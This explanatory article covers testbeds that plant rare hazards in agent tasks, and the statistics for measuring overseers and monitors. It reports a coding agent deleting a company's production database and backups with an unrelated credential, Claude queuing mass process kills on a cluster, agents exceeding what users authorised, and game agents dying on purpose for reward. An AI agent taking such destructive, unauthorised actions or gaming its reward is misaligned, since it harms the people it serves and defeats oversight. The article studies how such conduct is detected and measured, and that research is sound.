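# Testbeds that place rare hazards in routine tasks to study oversight

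## What such a testbed consists of and why it is needed

An AI agent is a program, today usually a language model, that uses tools to run commands, edit files and send messages, and takes many steps without a person choosing each one. Its overseer is the person or program that watches it and can block, correct or flag its actions. Nearly all of an agent's actions are harmless, so it is hard to find out whether the overseer would notice a rare harmful one. Researchers therefore build testbeds, which are artificial settings where they can study a safety question repeatedly without real harm. In these settings, a hazard is a point in a task where harm follows unless the agent avoids it or an overseer stops it.

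In April 2026 PocketOS, an American company whose software manages bookings for car rental firms, lost its production database. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* relays the account of the founder, Jeremy Crane. A coding agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate area for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It then used an unrelated connection to the firm's cloud provider to delete a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation. The volume also held the latest backups, and the newest copy Crane could recover was three months old.

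Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a near miss at the company, which develops the Claude models. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (units of running software on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. A second program that screens commands before they run flagged these actions. An overseer of such a session has to let many harmless commands through and still stop the one that can't be undone.

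### The case for watching an agent while it acts

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that neither testing an agent thoroughly beforehand nor checking its work afterwards is enough. Nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions open to an agent valued for its flexibility, and thorough tests of many-step behaviour cost more than most deployers can pay. Reviewers who look only at outputs miss errors, and a review after an irreversible action comes too late to prevent it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that where an agent can do something irreversible, someone needs a way to intervene during execution, such as a confirmation prompt before a high-impact action.

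*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every action as chains of action grow longer and more complex, so they should decide at set points, chosen by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which still run at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Longer runs without intervention make a harmful act more likely. If an agent has a one in a thousand chance of a harmful act at each step, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such act is about 1% over ten steps and 63% over a thousand.

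### What ordinary use cannot teach

How well overseers perform is hard to study in real use, partly because hazards are rare there. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. That is about 8,000 calls, but an email to a customer counts as irreversible, and most such emails do no harm. The estimate is also rough, because a model assigned the labels and the researchers could not group calls into whole sessions or tell real actions from simulated ones. Several of the riskiest groups of calls looked like security evaluations.

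Real hazards also go unrecorded. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the company tested its screening program on 10,000 ordinary tool calls and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, but only 52 real cases of an agent overstepping what its user had authorised. Collecting a real case requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a live session and someone to capture and label it. The program let through 17% of the 52, or about nine, so judging one case differently would change the rate by about two percentage points. A worse problem is that the 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The collection therefore omits dangerous actions that everybody overlooked, which matter most for judging human oversight.

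Approval logs alone are not enough to measure how carefully people review an agent's actions. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic interprets this high rate as a sign that many people click by reflex, which is probably right. But most of the prompts are probably harmless, so a careful reviewer and one who never reads them could leave rather similar logs. Telling the two apart requires knowing which prompts should have been refused.

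Waiting for more incidents is a poor way to collect data when a single incident may destroy a company's database. Each incident also happens only once, and only to whoever was watching, so it can't show how different overseers would handle the same hazard.

### The five parts

Anthropic's own attempt to get behind the 97% is a small testbed, and a convenient one to take apart. The company paid 1,053 testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work with an agent. Partway through each session the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval never ran anything dangerous. The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's screening program blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. (Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead, and the testers were not working on projects of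 their own, where they would have had more to lose.)

This experiment has all five parts of a testbed. The coding work is the routine task, and the swapped prompt is the hazard. A rule sets the hazard to occur once per session. The tester is the overseer and can approve or refuse. The experimenters know which prompt they changed, so there is a known answer. Each part can be designed in different ways, and these choices affect what a result means.

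The routine task must be long and ordinary enough for the overseer's attention to drift, and must include harmless steps that the overseer might wrongly stop. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a simulated back office of an online retailer, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock. The failed runs in its collection average 66 steps.

The experimenter may insert the hazard directly, as with Anthropic's swapped prompt, and so know for certain where and what it is. This is called a planted hazard. Canale and Soulis instead plant only something that invites a mistake, such as two customers with the same name or an outdated compensation policy beside the current one, and any mistakes that follow are the agent's own. This is more realistic, but it takes extra work to establish that a run really went wrong and that a single better action could have saved it.

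The experimenter also decides how frequent hazards are, and the rate is meaningful only with its unit, which may be a game frame, an action, or a whole task. Canale and Soulis show each overseer 87 runs, of which 62 (71%) fail. On their own, the agents had failed cleanly in 124 of 792 first attempts (about 16%). Making hazards more frequent in a test than in real use is called enrichment. It saves a great deal of time but distorts some results unless the experimenter corrects for it.

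As for the overseer, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when action is needed to reduce risk. They add that an overseer needs both the understanding to see when to intervene and the control to do so. Testbeds vary the control a good deal:

- Blocking: the overseer stops an action before it runs, as Anthropic's screening program does.
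- Replacing: in *ReplayRCA* the overseer sees the run so far before each irreversible action and may, once per run, substitute a different action.
- Flagging: in the benchmark of *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), a monitor picks out consequential choices that the agent did not bring to the user's notice, and locates the evidence for the user to check.
- Reviewing afterwards: Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people judge code that an agent had already written.

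A model that is good at using one of these powers may not be good at using another. Canale and Soulis had models supervise runs live and explain failed runs afterwards. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at explaining but was the weakest of the five live supervisors. On the same runs, it scored 14.5 points lower live than afterwards.

The known answer is hard to establish by human judgment because people disagree about what is dangerous. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by risk, and their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. An overseer's score against labels like these depends partly on whether it shares the labellers' attitude to risk. Canale and Soulis avoid labels by having a program compare the final state of the simulated shop with the correct one, including refunds to the cent.

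Even when researchers know the right answer, they need to check why a model gave it. For *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026), researchers planted 65 defects in copies of their software. The model that reviews code rejected 46 of them, but only 44 because of the planted defect. A count of rejections alone would have credited it with detecting all 46.

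### Misses, false alarms and precision

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of which are hazards, and an overseer decides on each. The numbers here are invented.

| | Overseer blocks or flags | Overseer lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 40 | 950 | 990 |
| Total | 48 | 952 | 1,000 |

The miss rate, often called the false-negative rate, is the share of hazards that the overseer lets through (2 of 10, or 20%). The false-alarm rate, often called the false-positive rate, is the share of harmless units that it blocks or flags (40 of 990, or about 4%). Precision is the share of its alarms that concern a real hazard (8 of 48, or about 17%). If the miss rate and the false-alarm rate stay fixed, precision falls as hazards become rarer, and a test needs more actions to estimate the miss rate reliably.

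The share of correct decisions is a useless score here, because an overseer that approved all 1,000 actions without reading them would be right 99% of the time, more often than the overseer in the table, which is right 95.8% of the time.

Reducing false alarms usually means missing more hazards, and vice versa. Anthropic's screening program runs a fast filter, then reasons more slowly about whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the real dangerous actions and stopped 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the slower stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The astrophysics researchers found the same tradeoff when they compared models as code reviewers. The models caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 planted defects that reached them, and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 sound changes. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model the researchers chose, caught the most defects and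 wrongly rejected the most sound changes. A miss rate alone is therefore not very informative, since a tester who refused every prompt would have caught every dangerous command. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate alongside its figures of 13.6% and 89%.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Studying oversight involves three separate questions: whether the agent causes harm, whether the overseer catches it, and whether the two together finish the task safely. A good answer to one is compatible with a bad answer to another. If the agent never attempts anything dangerous, even an inattentive overseer looks excellent. An overseer that blocks every action misses no harmful ones, but it also prevents the agent from finishing any task. A blocked agent may also try something else, which may be better or worse.

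*OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its interface, evaluates the overseer's decision separately from the joint result. In one component, the overseer sees the user's instruction, the current screen and a single proposed action, and must allow the action, block it as unrelated to the task, or block it as unsafe. In the other, the agent carries out whole tasks with added risks.

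*ReplayRCA* measures the joint result more directly. When the overseer replaces an action, the experimenters restore the environment to its state before that step, insert the replacement, and let the agent continue. They do this five times, repeat the process with the agent's original action, and subtract the original action's success rate from the replacement's. If the agent succeeds in four of five continuations with the replacement and one of five without it, the overseer earns 60 points, minus a fixed penalty of 5 for interrupting. Agents sometimes recover by themselves, and comparing the two success rates keeps the overseer from getting credit for that.

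Figures from real use tend to mix the overseer's effect with other differences between sessions. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those under the screening program. The overseer may account for the difference, but the two groups may also have differed in their users and in the work those users gave the agent.

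### Four kinds of setting

Researchers have built these testbeds in four main kinds of setting. In Atari games, the experimenter designates certain events as catastrophes, which are unacceptable even during training, and an overseer tries to block the moves that lead to them. In driving simulators, a supervisor watches an automated driver and takes over when a crash threatens. Programming tasks contain planted faults, including silent defects, which pass every check the reviewer is shown. Participants in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues often missed silent defects while feeling confident. Computer-agent environments give the agent a desktop, a command line or a simulated company to work in, where it may irreversibly delete, pay or send something. Some experimenters also give the agent an opportunity for sabotage.

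## How hazard frequency is set and how results are corrected for it

A test's hazard frequency is the share of its units that contain a hazard. Experimenters arrive at this frequency in five ways, which differ in how much control they give and how closely the test resembles real use.

The simplest approach is to let the agent work and count what goes wrong, as Canale and Soulis did with the first attempts in their simulated shop. These failures are realistic, but they become rarer as agents improve, so a testbed that produced many last year may produce very few this year.

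In simulated driving, hazard frequency often depends on a scene generator that draws road shapes, traffic or starting positions at random. Some of the resulting scenes are dangerous. The experimenter chooses the distribution but generally has to run the test to learn how many scenes contain a hazard.

Experimenters can set an exact hazard frequency by planting hazards on a schedule, such as one dangerous command in every 200. The hazards' positions should vary, or the overseer may learn the interval. The code-review test for the astrophysics software also used planted defects. Of the 116 changes that reached the reviewing models, 47 (41%) contained a defect, presumably a far higher share than in ordinary software work.

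A more extreme choice is to put one hazard in every run, as Anthropic did with its swapped permission prompt. This works well if each tester does a single session, but a tester who does several might start to expect the hazard.

Finally, an experimenter can run dangerous situations far more often than they occur naturally and then give those results a smaller weight. This method, called oversampling with reweighting, is the only one of the five meant to recover a real-world rate from an enriched test. It works only if the experimenter knows how common each situation really is.

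### Frequency per what?

In Anthropic's experiment, the hazard frequency was 100% per session. If each session had contained 50 prompts, one of them hazardous, the frequency would have been 2% per prompt, and comparing the 100% with another testbed's rate per action would be meaningless.

The frequency of hazards per action doesn't determine the frequency per session, because hazards cluster. If 100 sessions of 100 actions each contain 20 hazardous actions in total, the frequency per action is 0.2%. If those 20 actions all fall in different sessions, 20% of sessions are hazardous, but if one agent went badly wrong and produced all 20 in a single session, only 1% are. Someone planning a reviewer's workload needs the frequency per action, while a customer who wants to know the chance of a ruined session needs the frequency per session.

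### Precision when hazards are rare

Suppose that an overseer catches a share c of hazards and raises false alarms on a share f of harmless actions, and that a share r of all actions are hazardous. Then:

precision = c × r / (c × r + f × (1 − r))

The top line is the hazards caught, and the bottom line adds the false alarms. For an overseer with c = 90% and f = 1%, a million actions give these results:

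| Hazard frequency, per action | Hazards caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The overseer is equally good in every row, but at the lowest frequency a person checking its alarms has to read about 112 of them for each real hazard. To make half of the alarms real at that frequency, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.009%.

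Hazards can be even rarer in driving. Liu and Feng (2022) write in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that most research on unbalanced image data deals with ratios of around a hundred to one, while the ratio for dangerous traffic situations may be a million to one. At that ratio, the same overseer would raise more than 11,000 alarms for every real hazard.

Precision measured in an enriched test therefore doesn't predict precision in real use, but the formula makes it easy to correct if c and f stay the same. They may well stay the same for a program that judges each action separately, but this is doubtful for people, because the rarity of hazards can also affect how attentively they watch.

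### What a clean record proves

An agent that completes many runs without failing might be safe or might have been lucky. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance is 5% when np ≈ 3, so after n runs without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. It takes about 3,000 such runs to bound the rate at 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to bound it at 1 in 10,000. These bounds assume independent runs, so 3,000 repetitions of the same ten tasks would not be enough to bound the rate at 1 in 1,000.

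For an overseer, n is the number of hazards it faced, however many actions it watched. One that watches 100,000 actions and catches all 30 hazards among them has shown only that its miss rate is below about 10%. Bounding the miss rate at 1% takes 300 hazards, and at a natural frequency of 1 in 10,000 it would take three million actions to collect them. This is probably the best argument for enrichment. (Rarity also drives up the human labour of collecting labelled examples, which matters for the Atari testbeds.)

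Once failures are observed, the accuracy of the estimated rate depends on how many there are. With k failures, the standard error is about 1/√k of the estimated rate. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, say that an event with a probability of about 1 in 100,000 requires around a million samples. That many samples would contain about ten such events, so the standard error would still be about a third of the estimated rate.

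### Importance sampling, step by step

Importance sampling is the standard way to oversample and then correct. Let P(x) be the natural probability of situation x and f(x) the chance that the agent fails in it. The natural failure rate μ is the sum of P(x) × f(x) over all situations. Now choose a different distribution Q(x) for the test, and multiply and divide each term by it:

μ = sum of Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × f(x)

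The value is unchanged, but the sum is now an average over situations drawn from Q. The experimenter draws situations from Q, runs the agent in each, and scores each run 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The experimenter then multiplies each score by the weight P(x)/Q(x) and takes the mean to estimate μ. The estimate is right on average if Q gives some chance to every situation that occurs naturally and can end in failure. If Q leaves out such a situation, the estimate is too low on average.

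Suppose 1% of roads are hard, and an automated driver fails on 5% of those and never on the rest. The natural failure rate is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. A test of 1,000 natural runs has a 61% chance of containing no failures.

The experimenter instead uses hard roads for half of the 1,000 runs. About 25 of the 500 hard runs fail, so the raw failure rate is 2.5%, fifty times too high. To correct for this, the experimenter weights each run by its road type's natural share divided by its share of the test: 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for a hard run and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for an easy run. The corrected estimate is 25 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.05%, with a standard error of about 0.01 percentage points. Natural testing would need roughly 51,000 runs to reach the same standard error.

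The large weight on easy roads can make the estimate unreliable. Suppose the driver fails on 1 in 10,000 of them, which makes the true rate about 0.06%. In 500 easy runs there is a 95% chance of seeing no failures, and the estimate then stays around 0.05%. But if one does occur, its weight of 1.98 adds 0.2 percentage points, making the estimate about four times too high. The method is still right on average, but the estimate from a single test will usually be a bit low and occasionally far too high.

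Testing only hard roads would have been about twice as efficient if easy roads never caused a failure, but it would have missed any failures they did cause. A compromise is to draw some of the test runs from the natural distribution. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which studies language models that answer nearly every question in a benchmark correctly, does this while concentrating the rest of its sampling on questions where failure is likely. If a tenth of the runs come from the natural distribution, no run's correction weight can exceed ten.

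The same calculation works for an overseer. The experimenter scores 1 for each hazard the overseer lets through, and the weighted mean estimates how often a missed hazard would occur in natural use.

### Learning where an agent fails from weaker versions of it

To oversample hard situations, an experimenter has to know which ones are hard, and an agent that almost never fails provides little evidence of that. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) got around this problem for learned agents by studying weaker versions of the same agent.

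Researchers at DeepMind used two simulated settings. In TORCS, a car-racing simulator, the agent drives along a randomly generated track, and any collision with a wall counts as a catastrophic failure. In the other, a humanoid has to stay standing from a random starting pose, and it fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres.

The failure rate depended on the agents' training as well as on the distributions of tracks and poses. The researchers wanted failures to be rare, so they made the agents more reliable. Training the driver on sharper turns than those on the test tracks cut its failures roughly twentyfold, and adding recorded demonstrations to the humanoid's training cut its failures about fourfold.

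The median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes (runs from start to finish). Since an episode lasted at most 1,000 steps, that could be as rare as one fall in 110 million steps. Training took slightly fewer than 300,000 episodes, and even a random test of 300,000 episodes would have had about a 6.5% chance of showing no falls.

Uesato and colleagues therefore built a failure predictor, a neural network that estimates the chance that the agent will fail from a given starting condition. The finished agents failed too rarely to provide enough data for the predictor, so the researchers used records from earlier in the agents' training, when they were weaker and failed more often. The predictor's inputs included how far training had progressed and, where applicable, how much random noise the researchers had added to the agent's actions.

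To search for a failure, they drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with a fresh batch until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they used importance sampling. They drew starting conditions at random and accepted each with a probability that rose with its predicted risk (in theory, the square root of the risk is best). They then weighted each failure in inverse proportion to that probability.

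| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing (median of five agents) | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor (median of five agents) | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

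The estimates in the lower two rows fall within the factor of three 95% of the time. Finding one humanoid failure took an expected 77 hours of computing time with random sampling and six minutes with the predictor, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

The gain is much larger for finding a failure than for estimating a failure rate, because a search can stop at the first failure while a good estimate has to cover every kind. A kind of failure that the predictor underestimates will rarely turn up and will carry a very large weight when it does, like the failures on easy roads. The estimates settled fairly quickly in both settings, which suggests that the predictor had not missed any major kind of failure.

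The researchers also used the method to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved at different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. With the predictor, the researchers picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one they picked with random testing. Reliability rose and fell during training, so the last version was not necessarily the best.

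All this assumes that weak and strong agents fail in similar situations. Suppose the risk on a track is the track's difficulty multiplied by the agent's weakness. Testers can then learn which tracks are difficult from weak agents' records. Misjudging the final agent's overall skill does no harm, because only the relative risk of the tracks affects which ones get tested. But if the final agent fails in ways that the earlier ones never did, testers who rely on the predictor will test the wrong tracks.

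Failures during training may not show where the final agent will fail. A simpler method reran one humanoid agent from starting conditions that had caused failures during training. It found no failures, although the agent still fell from other poses. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing. The assumption that weaker agents' failures predict those of stronger agents seems less reliable for language-model agents. A weak one may delete the wrong file out of confusion, and it isn't clear that a much stronger one would fail on the same tasks.

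### The curse of rarity and accelerated vehicle testing

The problem is severe for cars because people already drive quite safely. Liu and Feng use a figure of about one fatal crash per 100 million miles for human drivers. By the 3/n rule, testers would have to drive an automated car 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it was no worse.

Liu and Feng, who describe a "curse of rarity", argue that more ordinary data is a poor remedy for the rarity of hazards, in training as well as in testing. A learning algorithm improves a neural network by averaging a small correction over many examples. If only a share ρ of the examples carry useful information about safety, the others add only noise to the average. Under an independence assumption, Liu and Feng prove that the variance of the average over all the data is at least 1/ρ times what it would be with noise from the informative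 examples alone, which is at least a million times if one example in a million is informative.

To train and test on the informative moments alone, someone has to identify them. They include near misses as well as crashes, because near misses show what the car did right. Even a recording of a crash may be mostly uneventful driving until another vehicle does something dangerous.

Importance sampling is also hard to use in realistic traffic. Each extra vehicle or second adds variables, and the variance of the weighted estimate can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Most such tests have therefore used short scenes with few other road users.

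*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) builds on a method that keeps the weights manageable by changing other vehicles' natural behaviour only at critical moments, when a different manoeuvre could lead to a crash. In the test case, a car overtakes two others, one of which may pull out to pass the slower one in front. The simulation lasts up to 20 seconds in steps of a tenth of a second, giving more than 1,400 variables.

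The researchers estimated the crash rates of three simulated automated drivers. Natural testing took between 70 million and 157 million simulated runs, depending on the driver. Changing the traffic at critical moments achieved the same accuracy with between 1.9 million and 5.7 million runs. Adapting the test to each driver lowered this to between 1.5 million and 3.7 million, 43 to 46 times fewer than natural testing.

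The method needs a stand-in model of the car to identify critical moments. Yang and colleagues tested one driver using a stand-in that drove more cautiously. The test mistook some scenes that were dangerous for the actual driver for easy ones and left them out, and its estimate did not converge on the crash rate from natural testing.

Averaging three stand-ins with different driving styles corrected the estimates for all three drivers. This is encouraging, but one of the drivers was identical to one of the stand-ins, and a real car may not match any of them. It would also be impossible to check a real car's estimate against 100 million natural runs.

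### Estimating rare failures of language models

A language model gives different answers to the same prompt because it picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution. A prompt that usually gets a safe answer may therefore occasionally get a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, without any trick to get round their safety training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the most likely answer complied with the request in 1.6% of cases, while at least one of 10,000 sampled answers complied in 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

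Importance sampling suits this problem because a model assigns an exact probability to every answer. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, then sample answers from the copy. Each harmful answer gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. To keep the weights moderate, they mix the copy's output with the original's or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling and could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

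These estimates were checked against 10,000 plain samples per request, excluding requests where none of the samples contained a harmful answer. The method is therefore well supported for probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000. Some of the published estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion, and the check does not cover them.

Long outputs make the weights unstable, because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the original model gives each token a probability 1% higher than the copy does, the weight after 1,000 tokens is about 21,000. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the altered copy to produce the rare event more often, but penalise it for departing from the original at each step. They increase the penalty when the weights become too uneven.

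They tested this on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million in the setting that was easiest to verify, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of estimates for such events were within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true probability. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion. But the events in that setting involve the presence of particular tokens, which is very different from an agent deleting a database.

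The method of Liu and colleagues starts many answers from the original model, not an altered copy. It pauses them at intervals and groups them by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It then generates more continuations for the likelier groups and fewer for the rest, and adjusts the weights to compensate.

Suppose 100 answers are in progress, each with a weight of 0.01, and one looks dangerous. The method might make 50 copies of that one, each with a weight of 0.0002, and keep 50 of the others, each with a weight of 0.0198. If five of the 50 copies end in the event and none of the others do, the estimate is 0.1%. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however one groups the answers, so bad grouping only wastes samples.

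*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a different method, which repeatedly edits a finished text and accepts or rejects each edit. When Yang, Mittal and colleagues tried that method on events with known probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, it never found one.

Research on oversight also needs examples of rare misbehaviour, because an overseer's score on clumsy, invented hazards may not carry over to real ones. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for producing transcripts that show a chosen behaviour and that the model could plausibly have produced by itself. No earlier training method beat the simple baseline of sampling from the model until enough genuine examples turn up, then training the model on them. Collecting those examples is slow when the behaviour is very rare.

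The methods so far mostly estimate the risk of one prompt at a time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small sample of prompts to forecast the highest risk among many. For each sampled prompt, they measure the probability p that the model shows the unwanted behaviour and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest prompts, the score tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts tried. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in their sample and extend it.

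Most of their tests used prompts that a model had written to extract instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. Forecasts of the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they would falsely reassure a developer. Even 90,000 prompts is far fewer than the billions that a popular model receives in a day.

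### The missing natural frequency

For a fixed prompt, the weights are exact because the model gives the natural probability of every answer. But nobody knows how often each prompt occurs naturally, or how often an agent encounters each combination of prompt, files, tool outputs and user replies.

Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without changing their meaning or trying to trick the target model. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of 25 rewordings. The risk from that request in real use depends almost entirely on how many people use that worst rewording. Angell and colleagues leave estimating natural frequencies to future work. Their experiments covered only single questions and models that do not reason before answering. Testing longer conversations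 would require a simulated user, whose realism would be a further assumption.

Other methods assume the frequency or require it as an input. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, though they acknowledge that attackers may adapt and users may put models to new uses. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that importance sampling over prompts requires their exact probabilities. For the rarest targets, this method often finds no prompt that triggers the event and therefore gives an estimate of zero.

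An error in the assumed hazard frequency distorts the estimated failure rate in direct proportion. If 2% of roads in the earlier example are hard, rather than the assumed 1%, the true failure rate is 0.1%, but the test still gives 0.05%. Companies that run agents could count situations in their own logs, which would help with common ones. But even Anthropic's count of irreversible tool calls was rough, and those calls are much easier to recognise than hazards.

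An experimenter who doesn't know how often hazards occur naturally can still report the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, but both depend on which hazards the test contains. If an overseer misses 1% of blatant hazards and 50% of subtle ones, its overall miss rate can be anywhere between those figures, depending on the mix, so it is better to report results for each kind of hazard separately.

Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is best reported for a range of hazard frequencies. Anthropic found a miss rate of 17% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4% for its screening program. If those rates held in general, about 68% of its alarms would be real when one command in 100 is dangerous, and about 2% when one in 10,000 is.

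## Atari games with stipulated catastrophes

Nothing in an Atari game does real harm, so researchers who want to study catastrophes there have to invent them. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) did this in three games to test whether an agent could learn to play without causing a single catastrophe, even at the start of training. The agents are long out of date, but the paper is still useful for its calculation of how much human labour it takes to train a reliable overseer when hazards are rare.

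The agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more. They were also model-free, meaning they had no internal model for predicting the effects of an untried action. When announcing the work, the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, pointed out that such an agent has to cause a catastrophe before it can learn to avoid one. This doesn't matter in a game, but nobody would let a car learn to avoid pedestrians by hitting them.

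### Three invented catastrophes

In Pong, a tennis game, the catastrophe was moving the agent's paddle close to the bottom of the screen. This is harmless in ordinary play, so the agent had no other reason to avoid it. In Space Invaders, where the player fires at aliens from behind barriers, the catastrophe was shooting one's own barriers. In Road Runner, a chase based on the cartoon, the catastrophe was losing a life on Level 1, which mostly happens when the Coyote touches Road Runner.

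Saunders and colleagues chose only "locally avoidable" catastrophes, which can be prevented by changing the action at the last moment. In Pong, for example, a paddle about to enter the forbidden zone can still move up. An overseer needs no skill at the game to block such a catastrophe, only the ability to see that it is imminent and choose a safe action. Losing a point is often not locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. To prevent it, the overseer would have to understand Pong well enough to recognise a mistake long before its effects appear.

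This makes the Atari testbed easier than some real oversight. Refusing one command is enough to stop an agent from deleting a database, but some failures build up over many steps. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes how an agent that makes an unverified assumption at its second step may base all its later steps on it. By the time something looks wrong, refusing any single action may not fix the problem.

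### How a classifier took over from a person

For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame of the game, which ran slowly enough to allow this. Two of the paper's authors did this job. Whenever the agent proposed an action that would cause a catastrophe, the person sent a safe action to the game instead, and the agent received a penalty in place of the usual reward. The system stored every frame, the proposed action, and whether the person had blocked it.

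The researchers then paused the game and trained a classifier, called the Blocker, to predict the person's decisions. The Blocker scores each proposed action in a given frame from 0 to 1 and blocks the action if the score exceeds a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold to avoid misses, because a miss allows a catastrophe while a false alarm only slows the agent down. Their method was to start with a very low threshold, which causes many false alarms, and raise it gradually until the agent could learn the game.

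After that, the Blocker replaced the person, and the game ran at its usual speed for another 12 to 24 hours. When the Blocker rejected an action, it either substituted one that the person had specified in advance or made the agent choose again. It stayed in place permanently, however well the agent seemed to be behaving.

### Two clean records and a partial success

Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Under the oversight scheme, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from one death in 200 frames to one in 10,000, but at that rate ten million frames would still contain about 1,000 deaths.

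The researchers also tested the Pong Blocker on agents that were not used in its training. Some had different network designs, one used a different learning algorithm, and one had previously received rewards for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker stopped every catastrophe and did not prevent any agent from mastering the game.

The agent that had learned to seek out the forbidden zone probably provides the best evidence of how reliably catastrophes are blocked. An ordinary Pong agent, once trained, attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 frames, so ten million frames would contain only about 100 attempts. Blocking all 100 would show only that the miss rate was below about 3%, by the 3/n rule. An agent that keeps heading for the forbidden zone presumably makes far more attempts in the same time, and from a wider range of positions.

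The forbidden zone in Pong was very easy to learn. The Pong Blocker was a tiny network, with two image-processing layers of four filters each and two further layers of ten units. Deaths in Road Runner are more varied, and an agent can earn points by dying.

### The failure in Road Runner

If Road Runner dies at the right moment, the player repeats part of Level 1. An agent that has not yet mastered Level 2 can score more this way than by moving on. Agents therefore tend to learn to die on purpose, which the Blocker was supposed to prevent.

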